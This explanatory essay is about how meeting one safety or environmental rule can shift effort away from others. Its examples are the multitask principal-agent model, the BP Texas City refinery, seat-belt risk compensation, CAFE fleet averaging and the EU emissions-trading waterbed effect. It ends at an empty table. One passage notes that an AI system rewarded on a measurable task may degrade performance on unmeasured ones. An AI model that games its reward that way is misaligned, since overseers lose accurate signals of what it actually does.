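# When meeting one safety requirement lets developers relax effort on others

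## How a rule on one thing can move effort away from another

In safety regulation, displacement is a fall in protection against one hazard that happens because a company has met a rule about another. It can happen without dishonesty, because regulators write rules about what they can measure, and companies also have to guard against hazards that those rules don't cover. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, recounts how an American power plant responded to lawsuits over air quality by installing scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals into the exhaust gases. The plant then dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

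Safety requirements for AI developers are partial in the same way. A company may have to test a new model for one danger, such as help with building weapons, but not for another. Whether passing that test lets the company work less on preventing other dangers depends mostly on budgets, staff and incentives, and other industries have a much longer record on this question.

A dimension is any separately identifiable hazard, product, place or party on which someone can spend safety effort. Displacement means that effort or protection on one dimension falls because a company has met a rule on another, and it can leave people worse off than they were before the rule. Neglect is milder, and means that an unmeasured dimension stays the same while the measured one improves. If a crash test strikes only the driver's side of a car, and the carmaker strengthens that side and leaves the passenger's side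 as it was, that is neglect. If the carmaker takes steel out of the passenger's side to pay for the work, that is displacement.

Displacement differs from cheating on a test because the measured gain is real. The driver's side is stronger and the smoke is cleaner, so an auditor who looks only for false reporting will find nothing wrong. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2018), the economist Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, treats the manipulation of a measure as its own variant of the incentive problem, with the American bank Wells Fargo as the example. Under sales goals that the bank checked daily, some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The number of accounts rose, but the bank gained almost no real business from them.

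### The forms a requirement can take

Suppose a chemical company has to guard against fires and toxic leaks, and an inspector grades its protection against each from 0 to 10. A separate floor is a minimum that each grade must meet regardless of the other, in this case 5. A company that gets 9 on fires and 3 on leaks fails. If the rule instead requires an average of at least 5, the same company passes with an average of 6.

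A total cap limits a sum, such as ten incidents a year across all the company's sites, so one site may have eight if the rest have only two combined. A ratio divides one quantity by another, such as incidents per million hours worked. The company can improve that ratio by having fewer incidents or by adding hours in offices where incidents are rare. The average, the cap and the ratio are all compensatory standards, which means that a good result in one place can offset a bad one elsewhere.

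Some rules apply only when a quantity exceeds a threshold. A company that stores more than fifty tonnes of chlorine, for example, might have to install detectors and write an emergency plan, which gives it a reason to stop at forty-nine. Such a threshold is not compensatory in itself, because good work elsewhere doesn't excuse a company that exceeds it from these duties. It becomes compensatory if the quantity measured is a total or an average.

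A compensatory standard is reasonable when a unit of harm is equally bad wherever it occurs, because it lets a company make improvements where they cost least. It becomes a problem when the harms differ, or fall on different people, and the rule counts them as equal. Separate minimum requirements avoid that problem, but only among the dimensions they cover. A company can honestly meet every requirement and still cut back on something the rules don't cover, which it might want to do because of its costs.

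### The multitask model

The standard account is Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a principal-agent model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it and bears the effort. In most earlier models the agent had a single task, so the only question was how to make the agent work harder. Holmström and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks and let the principal measure some of them better than others. Their leading example was the then-current dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

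The agent puts effort into each task until the added burden equals the added reward. In the paper's main case, the burden depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, so work on one task makes further work on any other more burdensome. If the principal pays more for the measured task, the agent shifts attention to it from the others. A principal who cares enough about the other tasks may therefore do best to pay a flat wage, even when one task can be measured well. Holmström and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling. A client can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but has no measure of courtesy or attention to detail. If those matter enough, the best contract in the model contains no bonus for punctuality.

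A small numerical version puts a safety rule in the place of pay. A company spends effort x on a hazard that the regulator measures and effort y on one that it does not. Each unit of either is worth 6 to the company, in accidents, lawsuits and bad press avoided. The effort costs

x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy

Because of the squared terms, each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The number k sets how work on one task affects the cost of work on the other. An extra unit of y costs y + kx, so when k is positive, work on x raises the cost of work on y, and economists call the tasks substitutes. When k is negative, work on one lowers the cost of work on the other, and the tasks are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions in a model of AI agents.

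Suppose k = 0.5 and no rule is in force. The company stops adding to x when x + 0.5y = 6, and stops adding to y when y + 0.5x = 6. Both conditions hold at x = y = 4. Now suppose the regulator requires x to be at least 6, so the company raises x to 6. If it left y at 4, its last unit of y would cost 4 + 3 = 7 and bring in only 6. It therefore cuts y to 3, where cost and gain are equal again.

The public has gained two units of x and lost one unit of y, so total protection falls if a unit of y matters to the public more than twice as much as a unit of x. For other positive values of k, the break-even ratio is 1/k. Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives the same result. With these costs and a perfect measure of x, the best reward for a unit of x is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of another unit of x and of y, respectively. At k = 0.5, that reward is negative if B₂ is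 more than twice B₁. The principal would then gain by discouraging the measured task, even though it is useful.

The kind of effect a rule has depends on the sign of k. Each rule below requires two more units of x than the company would choose without it.

| k | Effort with no rule | Rule | y under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x = y = 4 | x at least 6 | 3 | displacement |
| 0 | x = y = 6 | x at least 8 | 6 | neglect |
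| −0.5 | x = y = 12 | x at least 14 | 13 | y improves too |

As k approaches 1, the company in effect draws on a single pool of effort, and each unit that the rule forces into x takes almost one unit from y. That limit is Holmström and Milgrom's main case, which is why their conclusions about incentive pay are so severe. Real companies can fall anywhere on the scale, and researchers can't observe k directly, so they have to infer it from what happens to y.

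*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI systems themselves. The agent is the AI system, and in place of pay it has a reward function, the score that training pushes it to raise. The paper repeats the familiar warning that rewarding the measurable task may degrade performance on the unmeasurable one. In the case of safety rules for AI developers, the agent is the company that develops the system.

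### What makes two kinds of safety compete

Shared staff, shared money and managers' limited attention all push k above zero. The oil company BP is an unusually well-documented case. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP then set up an outside panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, which reviewed all five of its American refineries. The panel separated personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). It found that headquarters had sent the refineries so many well-meant initiatives that it overloaded the people carrying them out (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel thought this "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety.

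Spending can shift in a similar way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated the explosion, found that BP's maintenance spending rose in 2004, but that the increase went largely to complying with environmental requirements and responding to accidents and outages. Preventive maintenance still did not get enough attention.

Shared tools and skills have the opposite effect. An engineer who learns to investigate one kind of near-miss can investigate another, and an alarm system bought for fires may also carry signals from leak detectors. In Holmström and Milgrom's teaching example, the case for rewarding test results gets stronger if work on basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. The value of k is probably highest just after a rule arrives, because a company that must comply next month has only its existing staff, while one with two years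 to prepare can hire.

An employer can also change how much tasks compete for a worker's effort. Holmström and Milgrom show that, when tasks can be divided between workers, the employer should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. Strong incentives for the first worker then do not draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. The equivalent for a safety rule is a separate team with its own budget. Separating the work is not always enough, because a worker on piece rates can speed up by taking less care within a single task.

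A demanding target does not always displace other work, so theory cannot settle the sign of k in advance. England's National Health Service told its hospitals that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours for treatment. Critics predicted that staff would neglect work the target didn't cover and that hospitals would manipulate the figures. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2007) used data from all 155 hospitals concerned. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

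### Risk compensation

People can also relax because they feel safer, even when they aren't short of time or money. This is called risk compensation, and the classic case is driving. In the 1960s the US government required cars to have safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash (listed in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without belts and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant could find no benefit. On Peltzman's account, extra deaths among people outside cars matched the lives that the features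 saved inside them.

That strong version has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. A later article on HIV prevention, *Give PrEP a chance*, calls Peltzman's results erroneous.

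The milder claim, that riskier behaviour offsets some of the protection, has more support. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests support it, but most of those tests used aggregate data, which are a poor guide to how individual drivers behave. Research on helmets is mixed. According to the review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, one study found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, and another found that men rode faster with a helmet while women did not. The largest estimate comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that between 1963 and 1973 drivers raced recklessly enough to cancel the safety improvements to their cars, leaving casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers' job is to turn any spare safety margin into speed, so they are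 a doubtful guide to how other people behave. Some offset is plausible in general, but a claim of complete offset needs special evidence.

Managers can respond in the same way to a good safety record. In the numerical example, suppose k is zero, so the two hazards share no costs, but the company takes a good result on x as a sign that y is also under control. It lowers its estimate of the value of another unit of y from 6 to 4, and y falls from 6 to 4. Separate teams and budgets would not prevent this. The Baker panel described a similar "false sense of confidence" at BP, which had mistaken improved injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

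### What would have happened without the rule

A rule displaces effort only if effort elsewhere would have been greater without it. The BP case is weak evidence that attention to personal safety caused process safety to decline, though it is good evidence that a company can mistake one kind of safety for the other. The Chemical Safety Board found that managers' improvements between 2002 and 2005 had gone largely into personal safety while process safety "continued to deteriorate". But BP had also ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries shortly after its 1999 merger with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and in 2004 it challenged them to cut another 25%. An internal report from 2002 blamed the plant's condition on a decade of reduced maintenance. Process safety might have declined just as far if BP had never counted slips and falls.

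The opposite mistake is to overlook a rule's effect. If protection had been improving for years and then stays flat after a rule arrives, the rule may have stopped the improvement. A before-and-after comparison misses that loss, and the flat protection looks like neglect.

Gibson's study of air pollution comes much closer to an answer because it has a comparison group. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators press hardest on plants close to an air monitor that has breached the federal standard. Gibson compared plants within about a kilometre of such monitors with plants that did not face this pressure. The regulated plants cut their airborne particle emissions by 38 percent. In the published version, *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019), the same plants' emissions into water rose by 105 percent, a worsening that the comparison plants did not share. The two percentages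 start from different bases, so they do not show whether total pollution rose. Water pollution had its own rules, but they left wide gaps. The Clean Water Act's priority list named 126 chemicals, while the emissions register Gibson used covered 689.

Three earlier studies looked for this kind of shift under the Clean Air Act and found none. Gibson argues that past work typically treated every plant in an offending county as regulated, although regulators left most of them alone, so averaging across the plants hid the few real responses. If Gibson is right, a finding of no displacement may mean only that the researchers misjudged which plants were regulated.

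Comparing a regulated plant with an unregulated plant owned by the same company can make a rule look more effective than it is, because the company may have shifted pollution to the unregulated plant. Gibson also found that when a regulator tightened control of an average plant, air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 11 percent. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a study of the Act's ozone rules, found a larger effect. It estimates that companies fully offset the cuts at their regulated plants by raising emissions at their other plants and moving plants out of regulated areas. A plant whose owner has no plants under the rule is a safer comparison.

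## Fuel economy standards averaged over a carmaker's fleet

The companies in Gibson's study shifted pollution to plants that regulators were not pressing. American fuel economy law openly allows a similar shift, because a carmaker may sell vehicles that burn a lot of fuel as long as it also sells enough that burn little. Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975 to cut oil imports after the 1973–74 oil crisis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the programme. The dimensions here are the models a company sells and the states where people buy them.

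### How the average works

CAFE uses a harmonic mean weighted by sales. If a company sells q₁ vehicles of a model that gets e₁ miles per gallon (mpg), q₂ of a model that gets e₂, and so on, its average is

(q₁ + q₂ + …) / (q₁/e₁ + q₂/e₂ + …)

A fleet's average fuel economy is the number of vehicles divided by the gallons they would burn if each traveled one mile. Over 100 miles each, a car that gets 50 mpg burns 2 gallons and one that gets 25 mpg burns 4, so together they travel 200 miles on 6 gallons, an average of 33.3 mpg. If the carmaker improves the first car to 100 mpg, it burns only 1 gallon. The second car can then burn 5 gallons, which lowers its fuel economy to 20 mpg, without changing the average. Together the cars still burn 6 gallons, so improving the first has saved no fuel.

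An ordinary average of miles per gallon would be a much looser standard. For vehicles rated at 50 and 25 mpg, that average is 37.5, which a company could also meet with a 70 mpg car and a 5 mpg truck. If each vehicle drove 100 miles, the second pair would burn more than 21 gallons, compared with 6 for the first.

CAFE sets one average for cars and a lower one for light trucks, a class that includes minivans, sport utility vehicles and pickups. In model year 2009 the standards were 27.5 mpg and 23.1 mpg. Klier and Linn (2011), in *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards and the Market for New Vehicles*, point out that the difference gave carmakers a reason to modify cars with poor fuel economy until they counted as trucks. From the mid-1980s the average fuel economy of new vehicles drifted down because trucks took a growing share of sales, even though each fleet could still meet its own standard.

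Since model year 2011, each vehicle's target has also depended on its footprint, the area between its four wheels, with smaller vehicles getting higher targets. Individual models can miss their targets because NHTSA compares the average target for all the vehicles a company sells with their actual average fuel economy. A carmaker that switches from large cars to small ones improves its average but raises the standard it has to meet.

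A company that beats its standard earns credits, which it can save for later years. The reforms that introduced footprint targets also let companies move credits between their car and truck fleets and sell them to other carmakers. Trading extends the averaging from one company to the whole industry.

A company that fell short of the standard was originally fined $5 per vehicle in its fleet for every tenth of a mile per gallon. The fine rose to $5.50 in 1997, so missing the standard by one mpg cost $55 per vehicle. According to Klier and Linn, the American companies just met the car standard each year, Honda and Toyota consistently exceeded it, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz fell short and paid the fines. This suggests that CAFE was binding for the American companies, meaning that they would have done less without it, but not for Honda and Toyota.

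### Stricter state rules under a federal average

In the 2000s, fourteen states adopted limits on the greenhouse gases new cars could emit per mile, known as Pavley limits after the California legislator Fran Pavley. Because a car's carbon dioxide emissions are nearly proportional to the gasoline it burns, the limits amounted to a fuel economy standard stricter than the federal one for new cars in those states.

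Suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of cars in two halves of the country and just meets a federal average of 24 mpg. One half then passes a law requiring 30 mpg. Once the company complies, it can sell cars averaging 20 mpg in the other half, because the harmonic mean of 30 and 20 is 24. Leakage is the share of a rule's improvement that is offset by the worsening it causes where it doesn't apply. In this example, leakage is 100 percent.

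Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, showed that a small tightening of the state rules leads to 100 percent leakage if the federal rule binds every carmaker and the state rules produce no new technology. A large tightening can have a different result, because carmakers have to cut their prices to sell ever more large vehicles outside the adopting states, and at some point this becomes unprofitable. The company then exceeds the federal average, the federal rule no longer binds, and further savings in the adopting states are also savings for the country as a whole.

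To estimate the overall effect, the three economists simulated the American car market from 2009 to 2020. In the simulation, seven groups of carmakers chose prices and fuel economy, and households inside and outside the adopting states chose between new and used vehicles. The adopting states made up 41.5 percent of the market, assuming that Illinois and Delaware would join the original group. In the main case, new cars sold in the other states offset about 65 percent of the fuel savings, and used cars offset about another 5 percent.

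The used-car effect occurs because stricter rules make new cars more expensive, especially large ones, so some households keep an old car longer or buy a used one. Older cars tend to burn more fuel. If every state had adopted the limits, companies could not have shifted sales to an unregulated new-car market, but the used-car effect would have been much larger. With only some states taking part, small used cars that were no longer wanted there could be sold in the rest of the country, which would not have been possible under nationwide adoption.

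| Case in the simulation | Share of fuel savings undone |
|---|---|
| State standard fixed at 24.4 mpg, first year | about 80% |
| State standard fixed at 30 mpg, first year | about 55% |
| Main case, both standards tightening, in 2020 | 70% |
| State standard rising from 30 to 50 mpg, in 2020 | 53% |
| Every state adopts the limits | 24–39%, all through used cars |

New technology helped less than supporters of the state limits had hoped. A company that invents a cheaper way to save fuel can use it to improve cars in the other states too, but the invention also makes the federal average easier to meet, which lets the company sell more large vehicles. Leakage through new cars nearly disappeared only when the economists assumed that more than 95 percent of fuel economy improvements came from technology that could be used in every state, compared with 40 percent in the main case.

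Part of the simulated leakage comes from carmakers skipping improvements they would otherwise have made in the other states as the federal standard tightened. Someone comparing those states before and after could therefore have mistaken this displacement for neglect.

All of these figures come from a model and could not be checked against real sales, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal standards to a comparable level and the states dropped their separate effort. That outcome supports a common defence of state action, that it tests a policy and hastens a national one. The simulation does not count this benefit. In the simulation, saving fuel directly through the state standards cost $7.77 per gallon, compared with $4.52 for a federal increase that saved the same amount. In the published version, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*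 (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012), counting leakage roughly doubles the cost of avoiding a ton of emissions.

### Credits worth more than the fuel they save

An electric car, like a strict state rule, raises a carmaker's fleet average and lets the company sell less efficient vehicles elsewhere. Total emissions stay the same if the fleet standard counts the electric car accurately, but they can rise if it gives the car extra credit.

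Under the greenhouse gas standards that the Environmental Protection Agency set alongside CAFE, selling electric cars could let a carmaker's fleet emit more in total. If the limit is an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, a fleet of ten cars may emit 2,500 grams per mile. If one of the ten is electric and counts as zero, the other nine may emit 278 grams each. But for model year 2017, the federal standard counted each electric car as two. The company would then divide by eleven cars instead of ten, so its nine gasoline cars could emit 2,750 grams in total, or 306 each. That total is 10 percent more than a fleet of ten gasoline cars could emit.

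*Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2016) derives a formula for this effect and applies it to all the alternative-fuel vehicles that received such incentives. Each one sold in place of a conventional vehicle added between 0 and 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the type of vehicle and the year. Using official sales projections for 2012 to 2025, the paper estimates a total of 30 to 70 million tonnes. *Alternative-fuel-vehicle policy interactions increase U.S. greenhouse gas emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2019) adds the state laws that require carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. Those laws increased the number of vehicles that earned the extra federal credit, and the combination added about 100 million tons compared with a federal standard without such incentives.

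These are calculations from the rules and sales forecasts. They assume that carmakers use all the room the credits give them, which is reasonable only for companies that the standard binds. Michalek, Jenn and Azevedo, in *Unintended Consequences*, argue that the standards had become strict enough to bind nearly all of them. They add that abolishing the extra credits would stop electric cars from raising total emissions, but ordinary leakage would remain, so electric cars sold under a binding average would still save little or nothing in the short run. Michalek told Moore (2016), in *Federal Policy Reverses Benefits of Alternative Fuel Vehicles*, that encouraging these vehicles might still be worthwhile in the longer run if early sales speed up a move away from petroleum.

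The largest share of the 30 to 70 million tonnes came from older credits for flex-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or on a blend that is mostly ethanol. CAFE had a similar bonus that credited these vehicles with far better mileage than they achieved. According to Goulder and colleagues, a company that used the full bonus could meet the 27.5 mpg car standard with a real average of 26.3 mpg.

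Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the flex-fuel bonus to estimate the cost of tightening fuel economy standards. A carmaker minimizing its compliance costs will add flex-fuel equipment until one more unit of compliance costs as much that way as through real fuel savings. Researchers can observe the cost of the equipment, so they can infer the cost of the savings. Anderson and Sallee concluded that a standard one mpg tighter would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle.

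That result casts doubt on the simulation of the state limits. Its main case assumed that the existing federal standard put far more pressure on carmakers, equivalent to $50 to $600 per vehicle for each mpg. If the standard barely affected what carmakers built, they had little reason to relax when state rules made it easier to meet. Goulder and colleagues tested this by assuming that the federal standard put no pressure on carmakers in the first year. Leakage over the whole period was still 69 percent, because the federal standard was due to become much stricter. The high estimate therefore depends more on that planned tightening than on how carmakers behaved in 2009.

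A separate dispute concerned how to convert electricity into miles per gallon. The Department of Energy's formula divided an electric car's figure by 0.15, so a car equivalent to 45 mpg counted as 300. The Congressional Research Service's *Petroleum-Equivalent Fuel Economy* traces the factor to an incentive that Congress wrote for liquid and gaseous alternative fuels, which the department extended to electric cars in 2000. In a fleet of ten cars with a 30 mpg standard, one electric car counted at 300 mpg lets the other nine average 27.3 mpg, compared with 28.9 if it counts as 45. A federal appeals court struck down the factor in September 2025. Judge Benton wrote that it "artificially inflates" electric vehicles' fuel economy and that the department had no authority to use it. The department has since removed it in an interim rule, *Petroleum-Equivalent Fuel Economy Calculation*. The argument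 that the figure is inflated depends on measuring energy use. If the aim is only to save gasoline, 300 mpg is more accurate than 45, because an electric car burns none.

### Lighter cars and crash safety

Fuel economy can also compete with crash protection. One way to make a car burn less fuel is to make it lighter, and weight affects who survives a crash. In the multitask model, this can make k positive, because work on fuel economy makes crash protection harder to achieve. Averaging does not cause this problem, since a rule that required each car model to reach 30 mpg would also reward carmakers for reducing weight.

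American cars became smaller and lighter in the first years of the CAFE standards. Carmakers removed about a foot of overhang, the bodywork beyond the wheels, which reduced weight by roughly 700 pounds. High oil prices encouraged the same changes, so the standards were only part of the cause.

The standards could increase or reduce traffic deaths. A lighter car protects its own occupants less well, particularly when it hits a tree or a wall, but it does less harm to people in other cars. The weights of colliding vehicles become more even if the heaviest vehicles lose the most weight, but less even if small cars shrink while buyers move to large trucks. Klier and Linn report an estimate by the economist Mark Jacobsen that the original standards caused about 150 deaths a year. Bento, Gillingham and Roth concluded instead that the standards reduced deaths overall in *The Effect of Fuel Economy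 Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities* (2017). They found that the standards lowered the average weight of vehicles and widened the spread of weights, and that the lower average saved more lives than were lost to the wider spread.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the standards caused any additional deaths. The higher estimate describes what happened when carmakers changed the size and weight of their cars to save fuel. Even that estimate is not evidence that they relaxed their work on crash protection, for which they had separate reasons, including crash-test ratings.

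Footprint targets were a response to this worry. A company could comply with the old system by selling smaller cars, but footprint targets are higher for smaller cars. Jacobsen expected the reformed standards to have a much smaller effect on safety. Tying the target to size gives carmakers less reason to shrink their cars, but it can also reward them for making cars bigger. Japan tied its fuel economy targets to weight, and a study cited in the National Research Council's *Cost, Effectiveness, and Deployment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2015) suggests that Japanese vehicles may have become heavier as a result.

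The Trump administration has made a different safety argument for weaker standards. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* predicted that its new rule would save 1,900 lives by encouraging people to buy new cars. This argument relies on the same used-car effect as the Pavley simulation, in which people replace old cars sooner if new ones, which are generally safer, are cheaper. The prediction comes from the department that wrote the rule, and it depends on how many people would buy a new car sooner for an average saving of $1,300.

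### When averaging is worth having

The case for averaging is that it saves the same amount of fuel for less money. Improving a truck from 15 to 20 mpg saves 1.67 gallons over 100 miles, while improving a car from 30 to 35 mpg saves 0.48. If the two improvements cost the same, a company should start with the truck. A rule that requires every model to improve by 5 mpg forces the company to pay for both.

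The Pavley simulation supports this argument, although Goulder and colleagues are better known for warning about leakage. The federal rule had separate averages for cars and trucks, while the state limits had a single average for both. In the simulation, applying the state limits nationwide cost $2.99 per gallon saved, less than tightening the federal standards to save the same amount. Under the single average, carmakers could make improvements in whichever fleet was cheaper, and they got credit for persuading a truck buyer to choose a car.

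A standard that lets efficient cars offset inefficient ones suits fuel economy, because a gallon of fuel adds the same amount to oil imports and carbon dioxide whichever car burns it. The same approach does not suit crash protection, because a safer sedan does not protect the occupants of a more dangerous hatchback.

The rating also has to match the fuel people actually burn. *New Markets for Pollution and Energy Efficiency Credit Trading* (2015) notes that it is hard to measure energy use or emissions from individual vehicles, and CAFE relies on test results instead. It gives every vehicle in a fleet the same weight, however far its owner drives. If people drive the 50 mpg car in the earlier example 10,000 miles a year and the 25 mpg car 15,000, the cars burn 200 and 600 gallons. After the change to 100 and 20 mpg, they burn 100 and 750 gallons, so total use rises from 800 gallons to 850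 while the official average stays at 33.3 mpg.

Averaging causes the most trouble when a state passes a stricter law, or a driver buys an electric car, to cut emissions further than the federal rule does. If the average is binding, their effort mostly makes the rule easier for carmakers to meet, much as it would under a fixed emissions cap. Credit trading can make this worse, because a company that already exceeds the standard, such as Honda, can sell its surplus credits to a company that wants to fall short. Without trading, the company exceeding the standard would have no reason to relax when a state tightens its rules.

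### The US rule in late 2026

Carmakers no longer face the fines that enforced the CAFE standard. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Senate Republicans proposed in June 2025 to end the penalties, which had cost General Motors $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed the following month, set the fine to zero.

NHTSA then weakened the standards themselves, signing the final version of *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) on 25 September 2026. The rule covers model years 2022 to 2031 and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Regulators expect an average of 34.9 mpg by model year 2031 under the rule, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). Part of that gap may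 reflect a change in method, because NHTSA's proposal, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), left electric vehicles and compliance credits out of the calculations used to set the standards. NHTSA also proposed ending credit trading between carmakers, in 2028 according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. Tesla and Rivian, which make only electric vehicles, have sold credits to companies that could not meet the standards.

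With the fine set at zero, a carmaker pays nothing for missing the standard, and credits toward compliance are worthless to it. CAFE no longer gives companies a financial reason to offset an efficient car with an inefficient one. Selling an electric car in California does not allow a company to sell an extra large pickup in Texas, because it could have sold the pickup anyway. Leakage through the federal average should disappear, so a state rule or an electric-car purchase should save more fuel than it did while the average was binding. But the average also no longer pushes carmakers to keep up the fuel economy of the rest of their fleets. Those that used to just meet the standard now have the most freedom to let their fuel economy fall. Some may choose not to, because a new model takes years to design and a later Congress could restore the fine before it goes on sale.

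## Emissions trading: local cuts under a shared cap

An emissions cap limits total emissions instead of an average. Under cap and trade, a government decides how many tonnes of a pollutant an industry may emit and issues one allowance for each tonne. Companies get allowances free or buy them at auction, can trade them, and must hand in one for every tonne they emit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to companies that can't, which saves money in the same way as averaging across a carmaker's fleet.

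The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has applied this method to carbon dioxide since 2005. It covers power stations, heavy industry, airlines and, since 2024, shipping. According to *Beyond Control* (Willner and Perino, 2022), the EU chose trading because a carbon tax would have needed the consent of every member state. The cap falls each year, and Agence Europe gives the reduction factor as 4.3 percent from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent from 2028 to 2030. The dimensions here are the plants and countries that share the cap.

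### The waterbed effect

Suppose two plants emit 50 tonnes each under a cap of 100, and a national law makes the first plant cut its emissions by 10. It now emits 40 tonnes and has 10 spare allowances, which it offers for sale. The extra supply lowers the price of allowances until buying them costs the second plant less than keeping its own emissions down. The second plant then emits 60 tonnes, and the total is still 100. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

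A fixed cap stops national policies, good or bad, from changing total emissions. If a country closes its nuclear plants and burns more coal, for example, others under the cap have to emit less.

Opponents of national climate policies have used this effect to argue against them. Sandbag's *Puncturing the waterbed myth* (2016) recounts that the German power company RWE fought a plan to cut lignite generation in 2015 by arguing that the emissions would move abroad. Under a fixed cap, total emissions would indeed have stayed the same.

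A government can avoid the problem by cancelling as many allowances as its policy frees. Germany has done this on a small scale, and the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) records 514,000 allowances that Germany voluntarily kept out of the auctions. Willner and Perino object that society then pays twice, once to close a plant and again for the allowances. They argue that cancelling the allowances alone would be much cheaper, because companies could decide for themselves which plants to close. They see less conflict between a fixed cap and national policies that have other aims, such as developing new technology.

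### How the EU cancels surplus allowances

Companies can save unused allowances for later years. The recession that began in 2008 cut demand for them, and Sandbag put the accumulated surplus at about 2.7 billion by 2016. The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019.

Each year the Commission counts the allowances that companies hold but have not used. If there are more than 833 million, governments auction fewer over a 12-month period and put the difference in the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million. On its own, this only moves emissions from one period to another. A 2018 reform made the total itself flexible by cancelling, from 2023, any allowances in the reserve above a limit. This limit was initially the number auctioned the previous year, then became a fixed 400 million in 2024 (Streef, *EC Amending market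 stability reserve*, 2026). The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

In the example with two plants, the 10 freed allowances now add to the surplus. If the EU cancels 4 of them, the second plant can buy only 6. It then emits 56 tonnes, so the national law cuts total emissions by 4 tonnes, to 96, and the waterbed effect is 60 percent instead of 100.

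The share of an extra allowance that the EU cancels depends on how many more years the reserve keeps taking in allowances. Under the 2018 rules, the reserve takes in 12 percent of the surplus each year from 2023. If it takes in 12 percent of what remains of an extra allowance each year, 53 percent (0.88⁵) is left after five years. An allowance freed after the intake has stopped remains in full. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, therefore described the change as temporary.

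### What a local policy does to the total

A policy can also lose some of its effect before the carbon market reacts. If one country closes a coal plant, its neighbours may generate more electricity and sell it across the border, much as carmakers in the Pavley simulation sold thirstier cars in the other states. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, combine the two losses in one formula:

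Δe* = (1 − L)(1 − W) Δeᵢ

Δeᵢ is the change in emissions in the country that acts, and Δe* is the eventual change across the whole system. L is leakage to other countries under the same cap, with the price of allowances held constant. W is the waterbed effect, which operates through the change in that price.

Suppose a country cuts 100 tonnes, a third of which leaks to its neighbours, and the waterbed effect is 50 percent. After leakage, demand for allowances has fallen by 67 tonnes, and the waterbed effect cancels half of that, leaving a net cut of about 33 tonnes. If either leakage or the waterbed effect is 100 percent, the policy does not reduce total emissions, however small the other is.

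Whether leakage (L) is positive or negative depends on the policy. A carbon tax on power stations or a coal phase-out reduces domestic supply, so foreign producers generate more and L is positive. Subsidies for wind and solar power lower the price of electricity across the region, so foreign coal and gas plants generate less and L is negative.

Perino and his co-authors applied the formula to several policies using leakage estimates from other studies. They assumed the reserve would stop taking in allowances in 2030. Under the 2018 rules, this gives a waterbed effect of 21 percent for cuts made in 2020 and 53 percent for cuts made in 2025. The last two columns show the change in total emissions for each tonne cut at home.

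| Policy | Leakage | Cut made in 2020 | Cut made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
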